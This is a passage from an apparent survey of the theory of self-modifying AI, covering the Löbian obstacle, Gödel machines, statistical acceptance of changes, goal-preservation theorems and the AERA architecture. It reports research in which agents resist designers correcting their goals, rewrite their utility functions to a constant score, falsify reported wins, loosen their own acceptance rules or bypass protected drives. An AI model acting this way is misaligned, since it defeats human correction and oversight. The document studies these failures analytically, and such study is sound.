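Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed *parametric polymorphism*, a term from programming for code that works unchanged on many types of data. In a simple version, every generation uses one theory with a symbol κ, standing for an unspecified whole number. Under an added axiom scheme, if κ is above zero and the theory proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1. The scheme gives no self-trust when κ = 0, justifies trust in the κ = 0 version when κ = 1, and so on. One set of axioms therefore replaces the whole descending chain.

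Suppose B acts only after proving that the plant will stay safe for the next κ steps. From B's proof, A can conclude that the plant will stay safe for κ − 1 steps after the handover. Adding A's own step before the handover makes κ steps in total. A has now proved the same thing about itself that B has to prove, so the generations can continue with the same axioms. Someone outside the system can see that the argument works for every κ, and therefore that the plant always stays safe, but the controllers have a proof only for κ steps. The method also suits goals that the controllers can check step by step, which again excludes the button.

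The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested giving the successor less freedom. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), he considers a second agent that may think but not act, so the first agent decides what to do with the second's conclusions. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its source code it may rewrite.

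Other researchers used probability instead of proof. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász assign probabilities to all statements in a language, including statements about those probabilities. If the probability of a statement φ lies strictly between a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does.

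This works because the system can determine its own probabilities to any desired precision but never exactly. Consider the sentence "this sentence has a probability below 0.5". If its probability were 0.4, the system could verify that the sentence was true and would have to assign it probability 1 instead. If it were 0.6, the system would have to assign it probability 0. The only consistent value is exactly 0.5, which the system cannot distinguish from values just below it.

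But Fallenstein and Soares note that an agent built on this logic can fall into the procrastination paradox in almost the same way as a proof-based agent. Nobody could run such an agent either, because the probabilities are not feasible to compute.

### Self-trust in logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, describes an algorithm that can run on a computer, though very slowly. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. It might at first give a 10% probability that some distant digit of π is 7, and later calculate the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probabilities as prices in a market. The algorithm must set them so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

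Two of the results concern the algorithm's own future. First, its estimate of a quantity today approximately equals its expectation today of a later estimate. If it expects to assign 60% to a statement next week, it should already assign about 60% today. Second, its probability for φ, given that a later version assigns φ more than 90%, is at least about 90%. This is the probabilistic counterpart of the statement that A could not prove about B.

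The second result relies on deliberate imprecision, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains in a shorter account. The condition "more than 90%" takes effect gradually near the threshold, so the algorithm has only limited-precision access to its later probabilities. With an exact threshold, sentences like the one about 0.5 could cause problems again.

These guarantees hold in the limit, as the algorithm keeps running, so we can't use them to work out how large the error is on a particular day. The early probabilities can be almost anything. The results also concern the later beliefs of the same algorithm. A machine considering a redesigned successor needs guarantees about a different algorithm, and about its actions as well as its beliefs.

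### Does the obstacle stop the Gödel machine?

Fallenstein and Soares argued in 2014 that Gödel machines run into the obstacle in two places. They modelled an agent that takes a default action unless an untrusted "suggester" supplies another action with a valid proof that it is at least as good. A Gödel machine is nearly the same as this agent, and its default is to keep running as a Gödel machine.

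In the first case, the machine considers rewriting itself into another Gödel machine with the same axioms. It cannot prove that those axioms are consistent, so it cannot show in general that the new machine will make good decisions. The second case concerns the default of carrying on, which relies on the same axioms. The target theorem requires a proof that rewriting is strictly better than this default. If the axioms were inconsistent, the current machine could prove anything, and it might happen to prove and carry out the best possible rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that because the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that any particular rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

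The second argument is too general. In the lever world, the proof only needed an upper limit on how many points the machine could get by carrying on. No lever gives more than a point, so that limit holds whatever the searcher might prove, even from inconsistent axioms. The machine can therefore prove the target theorem without proving that its axioms are consistent.

The first argument also allows many rewrites. The target theorem compares the utility of two courses of events and includes no claim about soundness. If the new program is a loop that presses a lever, the machine can work out its behaviour directly, since the loop will never prove anything. If the rewrite only speeds up a subroutine, the old and new machines will find the same proofs, and their future decisions will depend on the same axioms. The machine still has to show that reaching those decisions sooner won't reduce its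 utility.

The obstacle is more serious for a rewrite that installs a new, open-ended proof searcher, which is the kind of change recursive self-improvement depends on. The machine cannot list everything the new searcher will prove or assume that all of it will be true. Unless the machine can limit the possible damage another way, it cannot justify the rewrite, even if the change looks sensible to a programmer.

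*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the obstacle to rule out full certification of a successor, and settles for approximate trust over a limited period. This is reasonable if "full" means a guarantee about everything the successor might ever prove, but a machine with a specific job may not need such a broad guarantee.

### Tiling without proofs, 2025 and 2026

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that any probabilistic agent would approve its successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. In the paper, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to make any of a particular set of possible modifications to that self. A property *tiles* if the agent has no motive to change it over time.

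Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. In the version called UDT 1.1, it chooses its entire policy at once. Demski and colleagues assume the environment rewards only outward behaviour. For every policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it, so self-modification is never strictly better. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent decides everything in a single calculation and never has to trust a later decision it cannot predict.

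An agent using UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately, which is more realistic but can give it a reason to modify itself. Suppose it has to choose a red or a green button twice, and can't remember the first choice when it makes the second. It earns $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, red is worth $4 and green only $2. It may therefore choose red both times, although two greens would have paid twice as much. The agent would gain by forcing its other choice to be green.

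The main theorem for UDT 1.0 assumes that such conflicts do not occur. It also assumes that a self-modification can change the agent's response to only one situation and cannot force further self-modifications. The agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0, but not which actions it will take as a result. Under these and two other assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

The weakest assumption is one that Demski and colleagues call "faith in joint argmax". The agent must expect its future choice to be at least as valuable as the best option actually is, without knowing what it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* shows that if the agent's expectation is off by ε, a self-modification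 can look better than it should by at most ε. The error therefore has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, for every self-modification it might consider.

Logical induction might provide the missing account of how an agent estimates the results of thinking it has not done yet, but Demski and colleagues explain why it is not enough so far. Updateless agents rely on their earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are nearly arbitrary. At any finite time, the inductor also assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a full description of its own beliefs is too long to be one of them. They suggest additional conditions on the inductor's beliefs, but only conjecture that these would give a better theorem.

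Demski has since turned to trust between different reasoners. *Abram Demski*, a project description from the research mentoring programme MATS, proposes using one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent progress by AI, to study when the first should trust the second. According to MATS, he hopes this work will eventually produce useful advice for engineers who build language models. The theorems so far concern agents far simpler than any language model.

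A commenter on Demski's 2024 post *seeking collaborators* considered work on the Löbian obstacle important for AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence. The commenter was more excited, however, about research that avoids the extra difficulty by assuming a fixed top level in the learning algorithm. The rest of the system could still become very powerful, and the top level would never have to approve its own replacement. Lenat's protected layer in EURISKO and the success-story algorithm's fixed undo rule were both such levels.

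A similar approach could make proofs practical again. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that programs that can inspect and change themselves should have to attach a proof to each modification. She sees recent progress in software verification and language models as an opportunity to do this. If the proof checker stays fixed and the proofs concern particular properties of the program, no generation has to prove that its successor's logic is sound.

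### Accepting changes on test

A system that accepts changes based on test results doesn't have to prove that its successor's theorems are true. If system A and its proposed successor B each handle 1,000 simulated emergencies and B does better, A can hand over control without making any general claim about what B will prove. Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about itself, but a test result doesn't depend on such a proof.

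But A's test of B covers only the cases in it, not the successors that B will accept. In the descending chain, A's proof that B was safe also covered C. With tests, B's score in emergencies may be a poor predictor of how well B will choose a successor. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues find that coding agents' benchmark scores are a poor guide to their potential for further self-improvement.

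Even when a test measures the right thing, some bad changes will pass by luck. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) limit the total risk by giving each proposed change a share of a fixed error budget. Suppose the budget is 5% and each change gets half of what remains. If a change must win every one of a series of independent head-to-head comparisons, and a useless change has at most an even chance of winning each, the first proposal needs 6 straight wins, the tenth 15 and the hundredth 105. The chance of ever accepting a change that is no improvement then stays below 5%, however many changes the system proposes. This guarantee applies only to the chosen measure of performance and requires statistically valid tests. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a system that makes fewer mistakes will also miss more improvements or need more testing.

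*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) examines this trade-off over an unlimited series of changes to a system's parameters. If every harmful change has the same 1% chance of passing the test, harmful changes keep getting through and the harm keeps accumulating. To keep the total finite, the test has to become stricter over time. The paper proves that, for a wide range of schedules for tightening it, an accept-or-reject test this strict will eventually accept too few good changes for improvement to continue.

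A stricter test doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that when a system uses a proxy measure to decide which changes to keep, its true score can fall even if its goal never changes. A Gödel machine with a badly chosen utility function has a similar weakness. Some limits also apply however the system checks its changes. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can determine, for every system currently certified as safe, whether it will still be safe after its next self-modification. An engineer may still be able to settle the question for a particular system and change.

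## Agents that are already optimal and agents that are not yet

An agent that already makes the best possible choices has nothing to gain from modifying itself. If it is able to, however, it might do so anyway and cause harm, for example by giving itself an easier goal. An agent that makes mistakes could improve by modifying itself, but it will also make mistakes in choosing its modifications, so it might get worse instead.

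Theorists have a fairly reassuring answer for optimal agents, but it doesn't apply to agents with flaws, which include every system anyone has built.

### Why an agent would keep its goal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) made the best-known argument that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves and to protect their utility functions from modification.

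Suppose an agent's utility function counts the trees it plants, and the agent could rewrite itself to count fences instead. It expects to plant 1,000 trees if it keeps its goal, and to build 1,000 fences and plant no trees if it switches. It has to choose using its current utility function, under which keeping the goal is worth 1,000 and switching is worth 0. The agent doesn't need any attachment to the goal itself, because keeping it is a good way to get trees planted.

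Omohundro made this claim for "almost all" systems and allowed for exceptions. For example, if a neighbour credibly promises to plant 5,000 trees in return for the agent switching to fences, then switching scores higher under the agent's present utility function.

Omohundro argued in words. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gave a mathematical version. He had designed agents that would not feed themselves false observations to get a higher score, and he wanted to know whether they might end up doing so by rewriting their utility functions. In his model, a policy π picks two things after each history h, an action a and the policy π′ to use from then on. The value of a policy is

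v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha)

where u is the utility function, γ is the discount factor and ha is the history with the new action added. The agent always picks the pair with the highest value. Hibbard assumed that γ is constant, that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. He proved that it then never changes its policy.

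The proof is by contradiction. If another policy were strictly better, it would have to do better than the agent's own policy after some observation. But the agent's policy picks the best available pair after that observation, and any pair the other policy could pick is also available to the agent's policy, so the other policy cannot do better.

The second assumption rules out the neighbour's promise, because the neighbour would have to look at the agent's program to see whether it had switched. Hibbard took the third assumption from the Gödel machine and asked why an agent would make the effort to modify itself for no gain.

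An agent that never changes its policy can still learn. Hibbard pointed out that such an agent cannot evaluate a better way of predicting the world by looking ahead, because it would have to use its existing predictions to do so. It learns by looking back over its history, using a procedure that is part of its policy from the start.

### Three ways to value a modification

Hibbard's result leaves a gap, because an agent that is indifferent between its current policy and a harmful one might switch. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) closed this gap and also showed that an agent's behavior depends heavily on how it evaluates its future. At each step, the paper's agent chooses an action in the world and its policy for the next step. In a second version of the model, it chooses its next utility function instead of its next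 policy. It can make either change at any time without penalty.

In this model, a policy takes the whole history as its input, so ordinary learning does not count as self-modification. For example, a Q-learning agent updates its reward estimates and may later respond differently to the same situation, but it is still following the same policy.

Everitt and colleagues count a Gödel machine's rewrites as self-modifications, because the new source code would make the machine follow a different policy. Whether the policy changes depends partly on how one describes the machine. Its original software and its inputs together determine every later rewrite, so an outsider could also describe all its behavior as one fixed policy.

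The three kinds of agent in the paper differ in how they calculate Q, the value of an action:

- hedonistic: Q = E[ u_next + γ V(π) ]
- ignorant: Q = E[ u_now + γ V(π) ]
- realistic: Q = E[ u_now + γ V(π_next) ]

E is the expected value, and V(π) is the value of following policy π afterwards. The hedonistic agent evaluates the future with whatever utility function it will have by then, while the other two use their current one. The realistic agent also takes into account that a modification will change how it acts.

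Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. At each step, it receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on whether its move was legal and whether either side has just won. A bug in the interface also lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose γ is 0.9, good play earns 0.6 per step on average, and careless play earns 0.1. From the step after the command onward, good play is worth 6 in total, careless play is worth 1, and a score of 1 at every step is worth 10. An agent that scores 1 at every step whatever it does has no reason to play well, so suppose it plays carelessly.

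| Agent | Utility function it applies to the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of typing the command | Value of not typing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the future one | present or future | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | the present one | the present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | the present one | the future one | 1 | 6 |

The paper has a theorem for each row. Theorem 14 shows that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to give itself a utility function that is always 1, even if it foresees how the change will affect its behavior. At worst, the agent then acts only to survive and keep its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop.

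An ignorant agent assigns the same value to any two courses of action that differ only in a self-modification (Theorem 15). It therefore has no reason to seek or avoid damage to itself. A Mars rover of this kind might drive into a rock that wrecks its computer because it expects to keep driving as well as before. Everitt and colleagues note that Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents, so only the rule about strict improvement protects them there.

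By Theorem 16, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by the original utility function, every policy the agent later adopts will also act optimally by that function in the situations the agent actually reaches. The proof takes one change of policy at a time. Suppose the agent's present policy is optimal, and the agent considers a successor that would choose badly after some observation. Every observation has at least a small probability in this model, so adopting that successor has a lower expected value than keeping the present policy, and the agent doesn't adopt it. The agent may break ties in any way, so it can still make harmless changes, such as a rewrite that acts the same way with less computation.

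A realistic chess agent would leave its utility function alone, but under the theorem it could still raise its reward by making the chess program report false wins. The theorem also doesn't help if the utility function was wrong to begin with. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct its goal. An agent built to learn its goal gradually may modify itself to stop learning. One built to try unpromising actions occasionally, so that it doesn't get stuck with a false picture of the world, may remove that habit because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

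The model also assumes that the agent knows exactly which of its actions will modify it and how. A real chess agent would have to find out what the command does, possibly by running it.

The main limitation of Theorem 16 for recursive self-improvement is that it assumes the first policy is optimal. It proves that later policies are exactly as good as the first, and it does not cover agents that could improve themselves.

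### An agent that is almost optimal

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) used the same model of self-modification to show that an almost optimal agent can do itself more than slight harm. They call an agent an *ε-optimizer* if the expected utility of its choice is at most ε below the best available. Utility is between 0 and 1 at each step, so an agent can gain or lose at most 1/(1−γ) from any step onward.

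Their main result concerns the policy that a self-modifying ε-optimizer is using at step t. On average, compared with what the original policy would earn from the same point, it loses at most

min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ) )

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the ceiling is 100, so the agent starts within one ten-thousandth of the maximum. The bound then doubles about every 69 steps:

| Step | Largest possible average loss from that step on |
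|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 101 | 0.03 |
| 301 | 0.20 |
| 501 | 1.5 |
| 701 | 11.4 |
| 918 and later | 100 |

After about 917 steps, the bound no longer rules out the agent earning nothing. Making the agent's error a hundred times smaller delays this only to about 1,375 steps.

To prove this, suppose the agent will lose δ from step t on. Discounting reduces this loss to γ^(t−1) · δ as measured at step 1. An ε-optimizer can lose at most ε by that measure, so γ^(t−1) · δ ≤ ε, and dividing by γ^(t−1) gives the first part of the formula. The second part is the most that any agent can lose.

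To show that the loss can be this large, Tětek and colleagues describe an agent with two actions, one that earns a point and one that earns nothing. The agent follows a numbered series of policies, each of which hands over to the next. With the figures above, the first 917 policies earn a point each and all the later ones earn nothing. Valued from the first step, the points the agent misses after step 917 are worth only 0.00994 in total, so the first policy is an ε-optimizer even though the agent earns nothing from step 918 onward.

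This proof does not depend on self-modification, since a fixed policy that earned a point 917 times and then stopped would lose just as much. But that policy would be a poor choice at step 918, and people usually want a program that comes within ε of the best in every situation. A fixed program with that property keeps it for as long as it runs, while a self-modifying agent may start with such a program and replace it with one that lacks the property.

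A possible remedy is to restore the original policy. Tětek and colleagues show that doing so loses at most ε in any situation where that policy is an ε-optimizer. In their example, restoring the first policy at step 918 would bring another 917 productive steps. The success-story algorithm also restores old settings, but only after the agent's reward rate has fallen.

The bound applies to the average over all possible outcomes, so an unlucky agent can fail much sooner. With the same figures, an ε-optimizer could adopt a successor that fails completely after a 1-in-10,000 event. The expected loss is about 0.0099, within the limit, but if the event happens at the first step, the agent earns nothing from then on.

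### When the agent's knowledge is wrong

Tětek and colleagues compare this with agents that always choose the best action according to their own, slightly wrong knowledge. These agents can also lose a great deal, but the limit on their losses stays the same over time.

Suppose the agent's utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step. One action is really worth 1 per step and another 0.98, but the agent values both at 0.99, so it may always take the worse one. It then loses 0.02 per step, or 2 in total with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. This is the worst case for an error of this size.

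Errors about the world can reduce an agent's score far more. Suppose a machine earns a point per step until it breaks down. It never breaks if run gently, but has a 2% chance of breaking at each step if run hard. An agent that believes both ways carry a 1% risk has no reason to prefer the gentle one, so it may run the machine hard all the time, which loses about 67 of the possible 100 points. The general bound on the loss for a belief error of 0.01 is 99.5 points, though Tětek and colleagues show only that this is within a factor of two of the true worst case.

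An agent can also discount too steeply. Suppose its builders want γ = 0.999, which makes the maximum 1,000, but the agent uses 0.99. It can have either a point at each of the next 69 steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for 69 steps and a point at every step after that. The agent values the two options almost equally, but by the builders' discount factor the second is worth about 867 points more.

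These losses don't grow, because the agent is a perfect optimizer by its own standards. Theorem 16 therefore applies with the agent's own beliefs and utility function in place of the correct ones. Each successor will act as well as the first policy by those standards and will repeat the same errors without adding to them.

The figures for different flaws are not directly comparable, because an ε of 0.01 for an imperfect optimizer refers to its total utility, whereas a utility error of 0.01 can recur at every step. A fairer comparison uses an optimizer that falls short by 2 points in total, as the agent with the wrong utility function may. The optimizer's bound also starts at 2, but it reaches 100 after about 389 steps. If an agent has both flaws, the bounds add up, so even a small optimization error makes the combined bound grow.

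### How much depends on the assumptions

Tětek and colleagues proved how badly an agent might do, and they stress that not every such agent will do this badly. In their example, every replacement moves the agent closer to failure. An agent with random errors might drift much more slowly, but they leave that analysis to future work. They studied the worst case to find out whether anyone can guarantee the behaviour of a powerful system. Under their assumptions, any such guarantee holds only for a limited time.

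The result depends heavily on discounting. Measured from the first step, the agent's discounted loss never exceeds ε, because the damage comes when utility hardly counts any more. That damage matters only to people who care about the later steps for their own sake, as designers might if they introduced the discount factor merely because planning for the distant future takes too much computation. Heavier discounting makes the decay faster. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound reaches its ceiling of 10 after about 66 steps. In a finite life without discounting, a point lost later counts as much as a point lost now, so the same proof shows that the agent loses at most ε from any step onward.

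The agent can also switch to any policy at any moment, and few real systems have that much freedom. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) models a more typical arrangement, in which a language model stays frozen and the agent can change only the text and code around it, such as its prompts and tools. This rules out many bad successors. Tětek and colleagues reply that an agent in a complicated environment may turn a limited ability into an almost unlimited one over time, for instance by influencing its operators.

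They also leave out human correction. A person who noticed that the agent had stopped earning points could reinstall the first policy with almost no loss, but only if the agent allowed it. Everitt and colleagues expect realistic agents to resist changes to their goals. This resistance keeps an optimal agent from corrupting its goal, but it also makes a flawed agent harder to repair.

The agent in the model also does not reason explicitly about its own error. Tětek and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent that knew it made mistakes might be more careful about replacing itself, but they note that its reasoning about its mistakes would be subject to the same mistakes.

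How much an agent can gain from self-modification depends on how far from optimal it already is. If the original policy is within ε of the best in every situation, no later policy can be more than ε better. With an ε of 0.01, the agent can gain at most 0.01 points and lose up to 100. An agent that earns 40 of a possible 100 points has an ε of 60, so it could gain up to 60. For this agent, the worst-case bound reaches its ceiling after only 51 steps and is almost uninformative after that. The result is therefore a warning about systems that are already very good, and it leaves open whether a poor system would improve or decay.

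### Improving today at the cost of learning tomorrow

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes a "utility-learning tension" in systems that are still learning, in which a change raises an agent's present score but weakens its ability to learn from data.

Their simplest example is an agent that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. The agent is allowed to raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its score on its examples. A higher degree always fits at least as well, so the agent may keep raising it. But polynomials of degree 9 can reproduce any labels on ten different numbers, even labels chosen by coin toss. Once the degree reaches 9, a perfect score on ten examples is no evidence that the agent will classify the next number correctly.

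The *VC dimension* measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way, and for polynomials of degree d it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues call a family learnable if some fixed number of examples is enough to get close to its best rule with high probability, wherever the examples come from. They prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee exactly when all the rules it could ever reach, taken together, have a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension at each stage isn't enough, because the families from different stages can together have an infinite one.

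Wang and colleagues propose two conditions for accepting a change. The new rules must belong to a family whose flexibility is capped in advance, at a level that depends on the amount of data. The error on a separate set of examples must also fall by at least a margin τ plus an allowance for chance. If τ is 2 percentage points and the allowance is 6, the measured error must fall by at least 8 points. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least 2 points.

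This also limits how many improvements the agent can make. If it starts with 30% error and the best rule in the capped family has 10% error, it can accept at most ten changes. To improve further, it would need more data and a higher cap.

The conditions protect the agent only as long as it cannot weaken them. Wang and colleagues observe that an agent that can modify its own acceptance rule might relax the cap to get a higher score, so the rule needs protection, and whatever protects it needs protection too. They suggest keeping the rule fixed, enforcing it from outside, or allowing only changes that preserve the cap, but they don't claim to have solved the problem. Lenat chose the first option for EURISKO.

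The evidence that agents would ruin their ability to learn is weaker than the theorem may suggest. Wang and colleagues' proof that an agent will go past every limit assumes a utility function that directly rewards flexibility, which few designers would choose. Their agent also considers only the immediate gain, while a more far-sighted one could count the later harm to its learning. The theorem covers data from a single unchanging source and requires a guarantee that holds whatever that source is. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often learn well without any such guarantee.

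An agent that lost the ability to learn would also be harder for people to correct. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) points out that people correct AI systems largely by giving them feedback to learn from. If an agent's changes to itself make it less responsive to new data, the feedback stops working, even if the agent never resists it.

### Where the Gödel machine belongs

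The Gödel machine falls between the two cases. Its initial solver may be poor, so it has a lot to gain from changing itself, and the theorems about optimal agents don't apply to its ordinary decisions. But when it decides whether to rewrite itself, it evaluates the options as a realistic agent does.

If its axioms are true, a program that must prove each change is a strict improvement also avoids the gradual decay possible in an ε-optimizer. An ε-optimizer may accept a successor that is 0.01 points worse than itself, then others that are worse still.

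This protection is only as good as the utility function. Suppose that a designer replaced Schmidhuber's usual undiscounted sum with a discounted sum, with γ = 0.99 and an unlimited lifetime, and that a rewrite would earn an extra 0.02 points now but nothing after step 917. Under this utility function, the rewards lost after step 917 are worth less than 0.01 points now, so the rewrite is an improvement, and the machine would be right to accept it if it found the proof. Even a perfect optimizer with this discount factor would accept it.

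A system that accepts changes without proof can start improving much sooner than a Gödel machine, but it needs some other way to detect when a successor is worse than the program it replaced.

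## Learning from experience in place of proof: the AERA system

AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture) changes tiny parts of itself and keeps a running score for each part, instead of comparing a whole new program with the old one. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) described the design and a first working system. Its thirteen authors include Schmidhuber, who invented the Gödel machine, and Steunebrink. In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), these two and Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University argued more generally for "experience-based AI", the class of systems that includes AERA.

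### The case against waiting for a proof

Nivel and colleagues wanted to control machinery such as robots, cars and power grids. Following the AI researcher Pei Wang, they assume that such a controller never has enough knowledge, memory, computing power or time. Its surroundings are too complex to describe fully and may enter states that neither the controller nor its designers have seen. They therefore expect the controller to do its best, but not to behave optimally.

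A proof that a rewrite is useful needs axioms about the agent's environment. In Futurism's *Avoiding Ex Machina*, Steunebrink argues that nobody can describe the world accurately in all its complexity or foresee where an agent will end up. Nivel and colleagues expect the Gödel machine's proof search to require too much computation even with good axioms. They also find the design too abstract, because it assumes nothing about the program it rewrites and so gives no guidance on which parts are worth changing. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* similarly criticizes most research on self-improvement for considering only whether an agent can prove a given change beneficial and safe, and not how candidate changes are found.

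This argument is strong for a robot in an unfamiliar building but weaker for changes whose effects stay inside the computer, such as a faster sorting routine, which programmers can sometimes prove correct.

The 2016 paper also repeats Steunebrink and Schmidhuber's warning about badly chosen utility functions. The warning applies to AERA too, because its designers write its top-level goals and could choose them badly.

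In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, a talk with the same title as the 2013 report, Steunebrink (2017) says that self-modifications should be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. The system then needs no proof in advance, because its later experience either confirms a change or counts against it.

### Models that predict and plan

AERA consists of a memory and an *executive*, a fixed program that runs what is in the memory. The memory holds facts, each with a likelihood and a period during which it is supposed to be true, and a growing collection of small programs called *models*. A model links a cause to an effect. For example, a model might link the command "move the hand by d" to a change in the hand's position from x to x + d. If the hand is at 10 and the command is to move it by 20, the model predicts that the hand will be at 30. If the goal is to have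 the hand at 30, AERA runs the model backwards to produce the sub-goal of moving it by 20. AERA uses the same models to make predictions and propose actions, so it has no separate planner.

A goal can pass through a chain of models until one of them produces a command a device can carry out. If there is time, AERA simulates the consequences of a sub-goal before pursuing it. It drops the sub-goal if its models predict that pursuing it would make a more valuable goal fail.

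Some models describe when other models work. Nivel and colleagues give a hypothetical example of AERA learning which buses go to Reykjavik University. Two yellow buses on line 19 with different licence plates go there, so AERA creates a condition that allows any plate. Yellow buses on lines 14 and 15 do not, so it creates another condition that blocks the prediction for yellow buses unless they are on line 19. These conditions are also models, and they compete on their own track records.

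Like Lenat with EURISKO, Nivel and colleagues kept the pieces of code small. Adding or replacing a small model has little effect on the rest of the system. Small models are also easier to reuse.

### How AERA creates, rates and deletes models

AERA learns from surprises, when a prediction fails or a goal succeeds without any model having predicted it. Suppose its goal is for an interviewer to say "thank you", and the interviewer unexpectedly does so just after somebody puts down a cube and turns their head. AERA goes through the inputs it has stored since it set the goal, removes those that existing models already handle, and builds a candidate model from each of the rest. One candidate links the thanks to putting down the cube, and another links it to the turn of the head. AERA's only evidence so far is that both events came before the thanks, and Nivel and colleagues admit that this is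 closer to guessing than to proving.

Other code checks each prediction at its deadline and updates the model's reliability:

reliability = correct predictions / (all predictions + 1)

The extra 1 lowers reliability most for models with little experience. A model that was right on its only attempt has a reliability of 0.5, while one that was right 90 times out of 100 has 0.89. If the cube model is right nine times in ten attempts and the head model three times in ten, their reliabilities are 0.82 and 0.27.

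AERA suspends a model when its rating falls below one threshold and deletes it when the rating falls below a second, lower one. If the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.2, AERA now suspends the head model but keeps checking its predictions in the background, and would reinstate it if its rating recovered. After five more failures the rating is 0.19, and AERA deletes the model. AERA can also delete models that it has not used for a long time.

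A long record makes a rating slow to change. A model that was right 900 times out of 1,000 would have to fail 800 times in a row before its rating fell to 0.5, even if the surroundings had changed at the first failure. AERA therefore uses a second rating, based on a fixed number of cases, to decide when to suspend a model.

A model can be reliable and still useless, for instance if it predicts only that the table will stay where it is. AERA handles this through scheduling. It usually has more to compute than it has time for, so it gives each possible prediction a priority:

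priority = utility of the model × urgency of the input × likelihood of the input

A model's utility is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the most valuable unmet goal the model has produced. A model that produces no goals has a utility of 0. If a model with a utility of 0.5 receives a certain input with an urgency of 0.8, the resulting job has a priority of 0.4 and runs before a job with a utility of 1 and an urgency of 0.1. AERA recalculates priorities often and cancels jobs that have become irrelevant.

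Nivel and colleagues conclude that AERA, unlike a Gödel machine, needs no protection against destructive rewrites. A new model usually starts with a lower rating than established ones, so it has little influence until it has made some correct predictions. AERA removes models only after it has observed bad results. Nivel and colleagues consider this approach similar in spirit to Schmidhuber's 1997 work on self-modifying policies. Unlike the success-story algorithm, AERA can delete a single old model and keep everything it has learned since.

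But deleting a model doesn't undo the actions the system took because of it. If a new model wrongly predicts that opening a valve is safe, the system lowers the model's rating only after the accident. Simulation helps only if another model predicts the harm, and in an unfamiliar situation there may be no established model that does. Nivel and colleagues accept that in a deceptive or hostile environment the system's rewrites could be useless.

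Continual rating may help protect against the gradual decay possible in an ε-optimizer, because the system can still drop a model that did well at first. But the ratings measure only whether predictions come true, so an accurate model that serves a bad goal will keep a high rating.

### In what sense AERA is bounded and recursive

Nivel and colleagues call AERA's self-improvement bounded in three ways. The mission sets goals to reach and constraints to respect, the architecture keeps some parts out of the system's reach, and knowledge and computing resources are always limited. Steunebrink later added ethical limits that apply to every task. (*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, uses the word differently, contrasting "bounded self-refinement" with open-ended recursive self-improvement.)

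AERA can add and delete models, but it cannot rewrite the executive, which includes the algorithms that build and rate models. It also cannot delete its *drives*, the top-level goals that its designers supply. Nivel and colleagues do not let AERA rewrite how it manages these goals, because it might then escape its constraints.

The protection has gaps. Models can change some of the executive's settings, including the thresholds for suspending and deleting models, so AERA can make its acceptance rule stricter or more lenient. When resources are short, AERA may also lower the priority of some drives. A drive that it cannot delete could still lose most of its influence. The 2016 paper adds that careful programming cannot stop a system from bypassing a drive by operating on its own hardware.

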